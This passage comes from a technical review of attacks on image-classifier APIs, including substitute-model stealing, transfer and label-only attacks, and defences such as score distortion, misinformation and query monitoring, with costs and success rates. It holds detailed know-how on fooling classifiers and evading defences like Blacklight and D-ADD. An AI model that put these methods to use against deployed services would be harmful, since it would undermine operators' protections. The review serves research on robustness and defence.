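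Targeted attacks, which aim for a specific wrong answer such as classifying a 3 as an 8, transferred less well. On MNIST, BIM produced the chosen label 57.2% of the time when the target model returned scores and 29.2% when it returned only the top label.

In later attacks, success rates differ less between models that return only labels and models that return scores. *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks* (2023) generates its training images with a diffusion model and reports similar success rates in both cases. This fits the results on accuracy, where better query images also made the attacker less dependent on scores.

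Training a substitute takes many queries, but the attacker can then make any number of adversarial examples without further queries. On the Azure model, a decision-based attack, which needs no substitute, used about 670 labels per example. At that rate, DaST, which used 20 million labels, would need fewer labels overall only if the attacker made more than about 30,000 examples.

### Copying a model's resistance to attack

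Some operators use adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels. This makes the model more robust (harder to fool) but requires much more computation. An attacker might therefore want to copy the model's robustness as well as its accuracy. A robust substitute is also useful for transfer attacks on a robust target, because an ordinary substitute's gradients differ from the target's.

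*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2024) showed that an attacker can copy much of this robustness from labels alone. Its method, DFHL-RS, generates synthetic images and then alters each one until the substitute assigns several classes almost equal probability. These images tend to lie near the decision boundary, so the target's labels for them show where the substitute's boundary should be. The attacker doesn't need the target's scores because uncertainty is measured on the substitute.

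The target correctly classified 82.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 47.9% of those altered by AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The copy reached 77.9% and 39.5%. A simpler approach, which gets labels for synthetic images and then trains the substitute adversarially on them, reached only 36.2% and 11.4%. On CIFAR-100, the target reached 56.8% on ordinary images and 26.8% on altered ones, and the copy reached 51.9% and 19.3%.

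Copying the CIFAR-10 model took 38.4 million labels, which would cost $3,840 at Amazon's 2016 price and take 21 years to collect at 5,000 queries a day. With half as many labels, the two accuracies fell to 75.8% and 36.4% in the best case.

The researchers also compared several substitutes in transfer attacks on the same robust target. Two of the earlier methods, MAZE and DFME, train the substitute on scores, while the method of Sanyal and colleagues trains it on labels. The table shows the success rate of PGD when each pixel could change by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

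| Source of the adversarial examples | Answers from the target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own weights | Not needed | 31.3% |
| DFHL-RS | Labels | 24.6% |
| Adversarially trained network with access to the target's data | None | 24.3% |
| Sanyal and colleagues | Labels | 14.5% |
| MAZE | Scores | 10.1% |
| DFME | Scores | 9.1% |

Both label-only substitutes did better than both substitutes trained on scores, so scores aren't necessary for transfer attacks on a robust target. Choosing informative inputs and making the substitute robust can matter more for these attacks than the detail of each answer. The comparison doesn't show that labels are better than scores, because the methods differ in many other ways and DFHL-RS used more queries than MAZE (30 million) or DFME (20 million).

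### Attacks that need no answers from the target

The main limit of the defence is that an attacker may not need any answers from the target. In the same comparison, a network trained without them was almost as useful to the attacker as the best label-only copy. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues' no-query networks did much better than their label-only substitutes. If an attacker has data similar to the target's training data, or can download a model trained on such data, the service cannot prevent transfer attacks by restricting what it returns.

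These examples favour the attacker because the networks were trained on the target's own training data. Demontis and colleagues tested a more realistic case by training targets on 5,900 images of handwritten 8s and 9s, and substitutes on 5,900 different images with ordinary labels. The substitutes were trained without any answers from a target, but their adversarial examples still transferred. The simpler substitutes worked about as well when trained on a fifth of the images. They found the same general pattern with classifiers for Android malware, although random forests were harder to fool when the attacker could change only a few features of each app.

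Public models make this attack even easier, because an attacker can download an ImageNet classifier for free and calculate its gradients without querying the target. *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023) used one such classifier, ResNet-50, to attack other ImageNet models. At each step of the attack, the method samples several slightly different versions of the substitute, so the alteration has to work on many models rather than just one. The average success rate was 91.3%, compared with 46.6% and 57.5% for two earlier methods that combined four architectures.

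A high average doesn't guarantee success against a particular service. In such tests, the substitute and targets are trained on the same 1,000 classes and the same kind of photographs, whereas a company may use its own classes and private data. According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, an attacker who relies on their own data depends partly on luck, while one who imitates the target can improve the odds by collecting more of its outputs. Attackers can combine the two approaches by further training a public model on labels from the target.

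For common objects, attackers don't need a public model, since they can train a substitute on images from a diffusion model, as Shi and colleagues did before their first query. For specialised tasks, such as sorting a manufacturer's own parts, the attacker still depends on the service. Papernot and colleagues' attacks suggest that the service's labels can be enough to train a substitute for these tasks too.

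Whichever substitute the attacker uses, the label returned by the service still shows whether each adversarial example worked. The attacker can therefore make several examples on different public models, submit them one at a time, and keep the first that changes the label. Even a transfer rate of 30% gives a good chance of success within a few attempts, unless the examples from every substitute fail on the same inputs.

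### Defences that change the model

To stop an attacker who makes no queries, the operator has to change the model itself. One option, based on Demontis and colleagues' formula, is to make the target's gradients smaller, so that a given alteration raises the loss less. In their tests, stronger regularisation, which penalises complex models during training, reduced both the gradients and the damage from attacks. Regularisation helps regardless of how the attacker obtained the substitute.

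Adversarial training can have a larger effect if the training examples are strong enough. Papernot and colleagues trained one digit classifier on examples with an ε of 0.3. Transfer attacks of the same strength succeeded 1.3% of the time, and attacks with an ε of 0.4 succeeded 10.3% of the time. Against another classifier trained on weaker examples, with an ε of 0.15, the same two attacks succeeded 38.5% and 71.3% of the time.

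An attacker with the second classifier's weights could fool it with only 10.1% of adversarial examples at an ε of 0.3, compared with 38.5% of those transferred from a substitute. Adversarial training had made the classifier's own gradients a poor guide for attackers, but the substitute's gradients still revealed its weaknesses. Papernot and colleagues call such defences gradient masking. Returning only labels has a similar flaw, since it hides the directions in which a model is vulnerable without making the model any less vulnerable.

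Making the model itself robust lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, whereas withholding scores does not. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 target in the 2024 experiments classified only 82.6% of ordinary images correctly, while the ordinary CIFAR-10 models in the ES Attack tests reached 91% to 92%. Attackers who had the adversarially trained model's weights still fooled it with nearly a third of their examples.

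## Adversarial examples found by querying labels directly

An attacker can find an adversarial example without training a substitute, by repeatedly altering one image and reading the target's label each time. This is a harder test of the third premise, that attackers can't easily rebuild the missing information with more queries, because every step of the search depends on the target's labels.

### Starting from a misclassified image

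A score-based attack starts with the original image and uses small changes in the model's scores to decide how to alter it. When the model returns only labels, nearly every slightly altered version of a cat photograph still gets the label "cat", so the attacker can't tell which alterations bring the image closer to a different label. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) describes this as a discontinuous objective, since labels flip only near the decision boundary.

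Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoided the problem by reversing the search. Their Boundary Attack starts with an image that the target already misclassifies, such as random noise that it labels "dog", and moves the image towards the cat photograph while keeping the label wrong. The attacker starts with a successful example and only has to make it look more like the original.

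At each step, the attacker moves the image in a random direction that keeps it at the same distance from the original, then moves it slightly closer. If the label is still wrong, the attacker keeps the new image, and otherwise tries another random direction. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways moves should leave the label wrong, so a much lower rate means that the moves are too long.

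On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, the Boundary Attack's final changes to images were about as small as those from attacks that use the model's gradients, but it took about 1.2 million predictions per image to converge. It needed far fewer to make the change nearly invisible. In one test, the attack started from a photograph of a dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, the image clearly looked like a cat to people, with no trace of the dog, but the model still classified it as a dalmatian.

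Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, which recognised brands and celebrities. The service returned confidence scores, but the attack used only the top label. Both models were harder to fool than the ImageNet classifiers, and some of the altered images had slightly visible noise.

### Finding the boundary's direction

The Boundary Attack throws away its failed steps, although each one shows which side of the boundary an image is on. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures too. Their attack places an image almost exactly on the boundary by bisection, then queries many points around it in random directions. It gives each direction a weight of +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right, and takes the average:

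estimated direction = (1/B) × sum of (weight × direction) over B probes

Suppose an image has two pixels and the boundary is the vertical line where the first pixel equals 0, with "dog" to the right and "cat" to the left. The direction at right angles to the boundary, called its normal, is (1, 0). The attacker, who doesn't know this, probes four directions from a point on the line:

| Probe | Label | Weight | Weight × probe |
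|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | dog | +1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | dog | +1 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | cat | −1 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | cat | −1 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The average is (0.6, 0), which points exactly along the normal. The attacker discards its length, which has no meaning. Random probes rarely give the exact direction. With only the first three probes, the average would be (0.6, −0.27), which is 24 degrees from the normal, so the attacker uses many probes to reduce the error.

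The attacker then uses the normal to get closer to the original image. Suppose the original is at (−2, 0) and the current image is on the boundary at (0, 3), 3.6 away. A step of length 1 along the normal leads to (1, 3), inside the "dog" region. A binary search along the line from there back to the original finds a new boundary point at (0, 2), which is 2.8 from the original. Another round reduces the distance to 2.4, and the smallest possible distance is 2.

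HopSkipJump's settings imply about 26 labels for each bisection on a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. The first round uses 100 probes, and later rounds use more. By this count, 5,000 labels are enough for about 16 rounds.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared the two attacks on 100 ImageNet photographs, again with ResNet-50. The table shows the median distance between the adversarial example and the original. This distance is the square root of the summed squared changes in brightness, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. At this image size, a distance of 12.3 corresponds to a typical change of about 8 out of 255 brightness levels.

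| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Any wrong label | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump | Any wrong label | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack | A chosen wrong label | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump | A chosen wrong label | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump produced adversarial images closer to the originals with 5,000 label queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. Getting the model to return a chosen wrong label was much harder, and the researchers reported that making the change imperceptible on ImageNet took tens of thousands of queries.

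### Query costs in recent work

Many newer attacks search for the best direction in which to alter the image. The distance the image must move before its label changes usually varies gradually with direction, even though the label itself changes abruptly. Measuring this distance by bisection takes several queries, but comparing two directions can take only one. Suppose the label changes at a distance of 10 in the current direction. The attacker tilts the direction slightly and queries the image at a distance of 10. If the label has changed, the boundary is closer in the new direction, and if it hasn't, the boundary is farther away.

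*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) added momentum to this search by combining the current direction with the trend of earlier updates and probing slightly ahead. One version, ARS-OPT-S, uses only the target's labels and draws its probes from a coarse 56 × 56 grid, which leaves far fewer directions to explore. Another, PARS-OPT, also tries directions based on the gradients of other ImageNet models, as in a transfer attack.

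The table shows mean distances for 1,000 ImageNet photographs with Inception-v4 as the target. These images are larger, so 8 brightness levels correspond to a distance of 16.4. CGBA-H is a 2023 attack that searches along a semicircle.

| Attack | Other models used | Any wrong label, 2,000 queries | Any wrong label, 10,000 queries | Chosen label, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | None | 44.5 | 11.7 | 19.5 |
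| CGBA-H | None | 15.1 | 4.1 | 11.6 |
| ARS-OPT-S | None | 25.0 | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| PARS-OPT | Two | 9.9 | 3.1 | 12.3 |

HopSkipJump does much worse here than in its own paper, partly because a few difficult images can raise a mean far more than a median. The methods in the table can still be compared with each other. With 2,000 labels, PARS-OPT got closer to the original image than HopSkipJump did with 10,000. CGBA-H, which used no other model, also reached a distance below 16.4 with 2,000 labels.

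Attackers without other models did much worse against CLIP, a model that links images with text. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the typical change was below about 8 brightness levels. With 10,000 labels, ARS-OPT, which uses no other models, succeeded on 30.7% of images, while PARS-OPT succeeded on 78.8% with the help of two other models. This gives the third premise some support for this target, but only if the attacker can't find suitable models to help.

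Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, tried to save queries by starting the search closer to the original image. In the kind of attack they improve, the attacker changes every pixel's brightness by the same amount and searches for the best pattern of pixels to brighten and darken. The change had to reach 93 brightness levels on average to flip ResNet-50's label when the pattern was random noise, but only 20 when it was based on the frequencies in the image. The attacker can calculate the frequency-based pattern without a query.

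The search also needs to find only part of the pattern. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that getting the signs right for the 20% to 30% of pixel values with the largest gradients is enough for attacks to succeed more than 70% of the time on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Labels and scores at equal distortion

These results show how quickly label-only attacks have improved, but not how much the missing scores still hinder an attacker. Measuring that requires comparing label-only and score-based attacks on the same target and with the same limit on the change to the image, because adversarial examples are easier to find when larger changes are allowed. *Back in Black* (2021) collects published results in which this limit differs. On MNIST classifiers, a label-only attack called RayS needed 107 queries on average when it could change each pixel by up to 0.3, while a score-based attack called ZO-NGD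 needed 131 when it could change each pixel by up to 0.1.

Researchers also tend to measure label-only and score-based attacks differently. *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) explains that label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump start with a success rate near 100%, so the important measure is how quickly they reduce the distance from the original input. For score-based attacks, researchers usually fix the distance and measure the success rate and the number of queries. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) ran both kinds on the same eight models but limited the largest change to any pixel for the score-based attacks and the total distance for the label-only ones.

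Part of the difference can be calculated. Suppose an attacker on the boundary sends q probes at right angles to one another, for an image with d colour values. A formula in Xu and colleagues' analysis gives the average squared cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true one, where 1 would be a perfect match:

with labels: (1 + (2/π) × (q − 1)) ÷ d

An attacker with exact scores also learns how strongly each probe changes the output, which raises the average to q ÷ d. With 100 probes on a CIFAR-10 image, where d is 3,072, the average is 0.021 for labels and 0.033 for scores. For large q, the label-only attacker needs π/2 times as many probes, or about 57% more, to get an equally good estimate.

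Withholding the scores therefore hinders an attacker surprisingly little at the boundary. Having to stay there is the larger disadvantage. A score-based attacker can measure useful changes anywhere, including around the original image, and can stop as soon as the label flips, but a label-only attacker has to find a misclassified image, bring it to the boundary and return to the boundary after every step. The 57% is therefore not an estimate of the extra work a whole attack requires.

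Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, ran 29 query-based attacks, some using scores and others only labels, on the same models, with the same goals and the same two measures of how much the input changed. They rank the two kinds separately, so their overview doesn't give a single figure for how much losing the scores hinders an attacker. The best attack of each kind used another model to guide its queries, which suggests that a good first guess helps an attacker whether the service returns scores or only labels.

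Some photographs withstood nearly every label-only attack of up to 10,000 queries, and Zheng and colleagues found similarly difficult photographs for score-based attacks. These photographs tended to be far from the decision boundary. Newer architectures such as ConvNeXt and ViT were also generally harder to attack than ResNet-50, whether the model returned scores or only labels. The number of queries an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on the model itself, and withholding scores does not change the model.

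### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation is the best-known case of gradient masking, which hides a model's weaknesses without removing them. A network learns from another network's probabilities at a high temperature and then runs at a temperature of 1. This makes its logits so large that nearly all its probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Small changes to the input then barely affect the loss, so the gradients almost vanish. Brendel and colleagues recount that distillation cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, and that the rate recovered almost completely once attackers used the logits instead.

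The Boundary Attack works without gradients or logits. On MNIST, its median squared change per pixel was 0.0036 against an undistilled network and only slightly higher, 0.0042, against a distilled one. On CIFAR-10, distillation more than doubled the median squared change, but the typical change per pixel was still less than one brightness level. HopSkipJump fooled a distilled MNIST model 86% of the time with 1,000 label queries and 99% of the time with 50,000, when each pixel could change by up to 0.3.

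An adversarially trained MNIST model was much harder to fool. With the same limit and 50,000 labels, HopSkipJump succeeded 11.0% of the time. BIM, which had the model's gradients, succeeded 7.4% of the time. Both rates were low because fewer images could be changed within the limit to get a wrong label, not because the attacker lacked information.

Returning only labels also masks gradients without moving the nearest misclassified image any further from the original. An operator who concludes that a model is robust because a score-based attack fails against its label-only service would repeat the mistake made with distillation. Measuring robustness requires using the model's weights or a strong label-only attack.

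Hiding the signal can still be worthwhile if the operator claims only that attacks will need more queries. Defensive distillation failed to make models robust, but a label-only service can still exhaust an attacker's query budget, depending on how many queries the attack needs.

### Charges, limits and monitoring

At the 2018 price of $1 to $10 per 1,000 image queries, the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries would have cost $1,200 to $12,000 for one fully refined image. The 2,000 labels that CGBA-H and PARS-OPT used would cost $2 to $20, which is very little for someone who needs to get a single picture past a filter. An account limited to 5,000 queries a day could make those 2,000 queries in less than half a day.

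An attacker who needs many adversarial examples must run a new search for each image. At 2,000 labels per image, 10,000 images would take 20 million labels, which would cost $20,000 to $200,000 and take 11 years on the same account. The third premise is therefore more plausible for attacks on many images than for an attack on one, unless the attacker switches to a substitute model.

However, rate limits vary widely. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright noted that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, 2,000 queries take just over a minute and 1.2 million take about 11 hours.

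A service can also monitor queries for signs of an attack. Ordinary customers mostly send different pictures, while an attacker refining an adversarial example sends hundreds or thousands of versions of the same one. *Blacklight* (2020) looks for these near-identical queries and detected the Boundary Attack after fewer than 40 queries on average, long before the attack could produce a convincing image. Score-based attacks also send many similar queries, so monitoring can work whether or not the service withholds scores. Withholding them makes monitoring more useful, because the attacker needs more queries and the operator has more chances to notice the attack.

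One drawback of monitoring is that the operator has to store some record of past queries and compare new ones with it. Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2021), in *PredCoin*, also object that nobody has shown that ordinary users never send similar queries. For instance, a customer who uploads successive frames of a video might look like an attacker. A record of one account's queries also does not include those an attacker sends from other accounts.

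PredCoin does not store queries. A small second network uses the target's scores, which the customer never sees, to flag queries that appear to probe the boundary. For a flagged query, the service returns the runner-up class half the time. In the two-pixel example, each weight would then be +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the average would tend towards (0, 0) instead of (0.6, 0). If the second network is right 97% of the time, Guo and colleagues' bound limits the expected loss of accuracy to 1.5 percentage points.

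Chen, Jordan and Wainwright suggested the simpler measure of answering "unknown" whenever the model's confidence is low. This widens the boundary into a band where the attacker can't compare two classes. According to Guo and colleagues, it works against attackers who want a specific wrong label but not against those who will accept any wrong label. For someone trying to stop a filter from recognising a banned picture, "unknown" may be as good as a wrong answer.

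## Label-only answers compared with other ways of altering outputs

An operator can round the scores, add noise to them, deliberately distort them, or replace them with the scores of a similar input, so that customers still get some idea of the model's confidence. But if a defence never changes the top label, it can't protect the model better than returning only that label would, because an attacker can ignore the scores.

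### The label-only floor

The argument has three premises:

1. The defence never changes the top label, so the attacker can read the true label from every answer.
2. The attacker is free to ignore everything else in the answer.
3. A label-only attack needs nothing except the inputs and their labels.

An attacker can therefore do at least as well against any label-preserving defence as against a label-only service running the same model. Altering the scores can't make the attacker's best copy less accurate than the best copy made from labels alone.

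Lee and colleagues acknowledged that their defence does not prevent attackers from training on labels alone, an approach that "applies to any defense that maintains top-1 accuracy". They aimed only to make the scores so misleading that attackers would have to discard them. On CIFAR-10, copies trained on the altered scores in three different ways agreed with the target on 10% to 22% of test images, compared with 78% for the copy trained on labels alone.

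Attackers who know or suspect that the scores are misleading can ignore them and use only the labels. An attacker who trusts the scores can end up with a much worse copy than the labels would have given. Misleading scores don't affect decision-based attacks, which never use them.

### Testing the argument on Caltech256

Tang and colleagues tested several label-preserving defences on the same target models. They measured distortion by adding the absolute changes to the scores in an answer. For example, replacing the first cat photograph's scores of 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01 with the label "cat" changes them by 0.38, 0.37 and 0.01, a distortion of 0.76. The largest possible distortion is 2, and the defences in the table stayed at or very close to a limit of 1.

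The table gives the accuracy of copies of the Caltech256 model made with 50,000 natural images. The attacker trains each copy on the altered scores, on the labels alone, or on an attempted reconstruction of the original scores.

| Defence | Trains on the altered scores | Keeps only the labels | Reconstructs the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 79.5% | 72.5% | 81.8% |
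| Reverse sigmoid | 76.9% | 72.5% | 82.8% |
| MAD | 66.2% | 72.5% | 82.8% |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.0% | 72.5% | 80.8% |
| ModelGuard-S | 71.7% | 72.5% | 75.2% |

MAD's protection looks strong only if the attacker trains on the scores it returns, which produces a copy that is 66.2% accurate. Discarding the scores and training on the labels alone raises this to 72.5%, as the argument predicts. Reconstructing the original scores raises it to 82.8%, almost as high as with no defence. The accuracy an attacker can get from labels alone is therefore only a minimum, and most of these defences left the best attacker far above it.

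To reconstruct the scores, the attacker generates a million candidate score vectors, applies the defence to each, and averages the candidates whose altered versions match the service's answer. This test favoured the attacker, because Tang and colleagues generated the candidates from the target's true scores, which a real attacker wouldn't have. But D-DAE, the attack that trains a small network to guess the scores, doesn't need the true scores and still reached 80.2% against MAD.

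### Rounding and top-k scores

Probabilities rounded to one decimal can still convey much more information than a label. With ten classes, there are 92,378 ways to divide a total of 1 into tenths, compared with only ten possible labels. This rounding lowered the accuracy of the best copy by half a point on CIFAR-10 and by five points on the bird data set, CUB200. The loss is probably larger for the birds because a model that spreads its probability over 200 species gives most of them less than 0.05, which rounds to zero. In the hummingbird photograph described earlier, the two leading species scored 0.14 and 0.12. Both would round to 0.1, so the service would have to return the top label separately.

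A service can also return only the k highest scores. For the hummingbird photograph, the top two scores leave a probability of 0.74 for the other 198 species. The attacker can divide it equally among them, as Yuan and colleagues did when they had only the top score. Even returning the names of the top two classes without scores would help an attacker, who would no longer need the extra query that Wang and colleagues' attack uses to look for the runner-up.

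### Misleading scores

Lee and colleagues' defence, the reverse sigmoid, changes each score y to

altered score = α × [y − β × (σ(γ × σ⁻¹(y)) − 1/2)]

σ is the sigmoid function from the two-class example, and σ⁻¹ is its inverse. The operator chooses β and γ, and α rescales the scores to add up to 1. The formula lowers high scores and raises low ones, and different scores can end up the same. With β at 0.4 and γ at 0.2, for example, scores of 0.001 and 0.07 both become about 0.121 before rescaling, so an attacker who sees 0.121 can't tell which was the original.

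With K classes, this ambiguity can leave up to 2^K possible original outputs for one answer. Yet in Tang and colleagues' tests, averaging the plausible originals gave the attacker a good enough estimate to make the defence almost useless. The reverse sigmoid can also change the top label when two classes are close. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues' protected model kept the original top label for only 85% of the test images, although its accuracy fell by just two percentage points.

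Maximising angular deviation (MAD) alters the scores to misdirect the attacker's training. Training on each answer moves the substitute's weights in a certain direction, and the scores are chosen to turn this direction as far as possible from the one the true scores would have given. The operator doesn't have the attacker's substitute, so it calculates these directions on an untrained network. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Isolation and Induction* that MAD's official code makes a separate gradient calculation for every class, which slows down the service.

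MAD can also run without preserving the top label, but this gives a poor trade-off between accuracy and protection. In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) increased the distortion until the protected models' accuracy fell to zero. Copies of the digit and flower classifiers were still almost 50% accurate because the altered scores remained correlated with the true ones.

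ModelGuard-W, one of two defences that Tang and colleagues designed, shifts as much probability as the distortion limit allows to the classes with the lowest predicted probabilities. Of the defences in the table, it did the most damage to a copy trained on the altered scores, but its changes were easy to reverse.

An attacker can undo these defences because each follows a fixed rule, which the attacker can apply to candidate scores. Adding fresh random noise to every answer doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can repeat the query and average the results.

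### One answer for many score vectors

Tang and colleagues' other defence, ModelGuard-S, returns the same score vector for many inputs whose original scores differ. For each class, the service keeps a list of score vectors it has already returned. When a query arrives, the service searches the predicted class's list and returns the first vector within the distortion limit. If there is none, it returns the query's own vector unchanged and adds it to the end of the list.

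Suppose the first cat photograph is also the first query. The service returns its true scores, 0.62, 0.37 and 0.01, and stores them. The much clearer photograph has scores of about 0.995, 0.004 and 0.001, which differ from the stored ones by a total of 0.75. With a limit of 1, the service returns the stored scores again, and the attacker can't tell the two photographs apart.

Returning the nearest stored vector would reduce the distortion but reveal more. A vector added later might be nearer to an old query than the one the service first returned. Repeating the query would then give a different answer, showing the attacker that the true scores lay near the dividing line between the two vectors. Tang and colleagues tested this by sending 50,000 queries twice. Between 393 and 2,443 answers changed, depending on the model, and averaging the two answers brought the attacker closer to the true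 scores. On Caltech256, the average error for these queries fell from 0.300 to 0.193. Always using the first suitable vector prevents this, because later additions never change an old answer.

Tang and colleagues also proved a limit on how well any attacker can recover the original scores. Divided evenly among the scores, it is

average squared error ≥ e^(2h) ÷ (2πe)

where h measures how uncertain the attacker remains about each score after seeing the service's answers. Suppose the service rounds a score to 0.6, so the attacker knows only that it lies between 0.55 and 0.65. If all values in that range are equally likely, h is ln(0.1), and the squared error must be at least 0.01 ÷ 17.1, or about 0.0006. This corresponds to a typical error of at least 0.024. The best possible guess, 0.6, has a typical error of 0.029, so the bound is fairly tight here. (In a full score vector, the calculation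 has to leave out one score, because the others determine it.)

ModelGuard-S raises h by making each answer stand for a much wider range of original scores. A label-only service is the extreme case, with one answer for each class. The bound limits how accurately an attacker can recover the scores, but not how accurate the copied model can be, because the attacker can train on the labels without recovering the scores.

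### ModelGuard-S and label-only answers

The next table compares the most accurate copy that any of Tang and colleagues' attacks produced against each defence.

| Target model | Rounding | ModelGuard-S | Label only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 81.8% | 75.2% | 75.8% |
| CUB200 | 66.3% | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.8% | 59.7% | 61.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.4% | 85.4% | 86.2% |

ModelGuard-S is at best as strong as returning only labels on three of the four models, as the floor argument implies, and about two points weaker on CUB200. These figures show it slightly ahead on the first three because of the choice of attacks. The best label-only attack on all four models was smoothing, which averages the answers for three altered copies of each image. Against ModelGuard-S, Tang and colleagues averaged the altered scores instead of the labels. But ModelGuard-S leaves the labels unchanged, so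 an attacker could have averaged those and reached the same 75.8%, 61.2% and 86.2% as against label-only answers.

Returning only labels had a clearer advantage against attackers who generated synthetic images from a small starting set. On Caltech256, their best copy reached 43.3% against ModelGuard-S and 32.0% against labels alone. Labels alone also did better on the other three models, by between one and four points.

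ModelGuard-S distorts the scores by at most 1.0, compared with maximums of 1.8 to 2.0 for returning only the label. Tang and colleagues measured the label-only maximums on the attacker's queries, many of which showed things the target had never learned to recognise. The distortion from returning only the label is 2 × (1 − p), where p is the top class's probability, so it reaches 1.99 only when p is about 0.005. For an image with a top probability of 0.99, the distortion is just 0.02. ModelGuard-S doesn't offer better protection against the best attacker, so the case for it depends on how much customers value approximate scores.

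### Wrong labels for unfamiliar inputs

An operator can push attackers below the floor only by sometimes returning the wrong label, which breaks the first premise. Honest customers will accept wrong labels only if they rarely receive them, so the service needs some way to recognise attackers.

Kariyappa and Qureshi's defence, Adaptive Misinformation, relies on attackers lacking images like those in the target's training set and having to send unfamiliar ones. The target tends to give these a low top probability, and the operator can strengthen this tendency by training it to spread probability evenly across the classes when shown unrelated images. When the top probability falls below a threshold, the service returns the output of a second network trained to give wrong answers. Tang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3 for their bird classifier, so a photograph with a top probability of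 0.14 would get a wrong answer.

On a classifier for 17 kinds of flower, Kariyappa and Qureshi reduced the copy's accuracy to 14.3%, compared with 63.6% for MAD, but the same setting lowered the target's accuracy from 98.2% to about 91%. At milder settings, they report reducing the copy's accuracy by up to 40% while lowering accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%.

In Tang and colleagues' tests, Adaptive Misinformation worked much better when the service also withheld the scores. The table gives results for plain training on labels, with and without this defence.

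| Target model | Loss of the target's accuracy | Copy from true labels | Copy from labels with misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 1.5 points | 72.5% | 67.2% |
| CUB200 | 1.0 point | 49.1% | 27.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8 points | 55.5% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.3 points | 83.5% | 80.3% |

When the service also returned scores, plain training gave 76.2% on Caltech256 and 52.1% on CUB200, and the generous reconstruction attack removed the protection entirely. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest that scores are a risk partly because an attacker can keep only the answers with a high top probability, treating them as genuine. They propose adjusting the two networks so that their top scores look alike, but a label-only service already hides this clue. Tang and colleagues didn't test this defence against averaging labels over altered copies, so the figures in the last column may be too low.

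Adaptive Misinformation fails if the attacker's inputs resemble the training data. Guo and colleagues tested it against Papernot and colleagues' attack, starting with 150 images from the target's training set. On MNIST, the copy trained only on labels was 72.8% accurate with no defence and 73.2% with Adaptive Misinformation.

### Random labels for suspicious accounts

It is hard to tell from a single query whether the sender is an attacker, because an honest customer may send an unusual image and an attacker may send an ordinary one. In *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead judge each account by its recent queries. Their defence, D-ADD, stores the features that the target model computed for each account's last 64 queries, or 256 for a CIFAR-100 model, rather than the images themselves. For each class, it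 compares the average and spread of these features with those of the training images.

With a single feature, the distance between the two groups is

(difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

Suppose the training images of cats have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, while the images that the model has labelled "cat" for one account have an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 3. The distance is (8 − 5)² + (3 − 1)² = 13. The service weights each class's distance by the class's share of the account's queries and adds the results. If the total exceeds a threshold, the service returns a random label.

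Mei and colleagues tested D-ADD against Sanyal and colleagues' label-only attack. Without D-ADD, the attack produced copies with 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 68.7% on CIFAR-100. With it, the copies' accuracy fell to 10.9% and 1.3%, about the same as guessing. The target models lost at most 0.09 percentage points of accuracy on their own test images.

D-ADD may do more harm to customers whose pictures differ from the training set. To imitate such customers, Mei and colleagues sent photographs from another collection, STL-10, to the CIFAR-10 model. With a shorter window of 16 queries and a threshold that accepted 95% of honest queries, D-ADD missed only 1.1% of the attacker's queries. But the other 5% of honest queries would get random labels. A customer can't tell a random label from a real prediction, so this error could do more harm than a missing score.

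Attackers can try to hide unfamiliar images among genuine ones. In one test of D-ADD on CIFAR-10, the attacker included 5,000 images from the target's own kind of data, about a tenth of the total, and the copy reached only 25.9% accuracy. A copy trained on labels for those 5,000 images alone reached 70.8%. Mei and colleagues count this as a success for the defence, because the unfamiliar images no longer helped the attacker. But the result also shows that D-ADD offers little protection against someone who already has several thousand suitable images.

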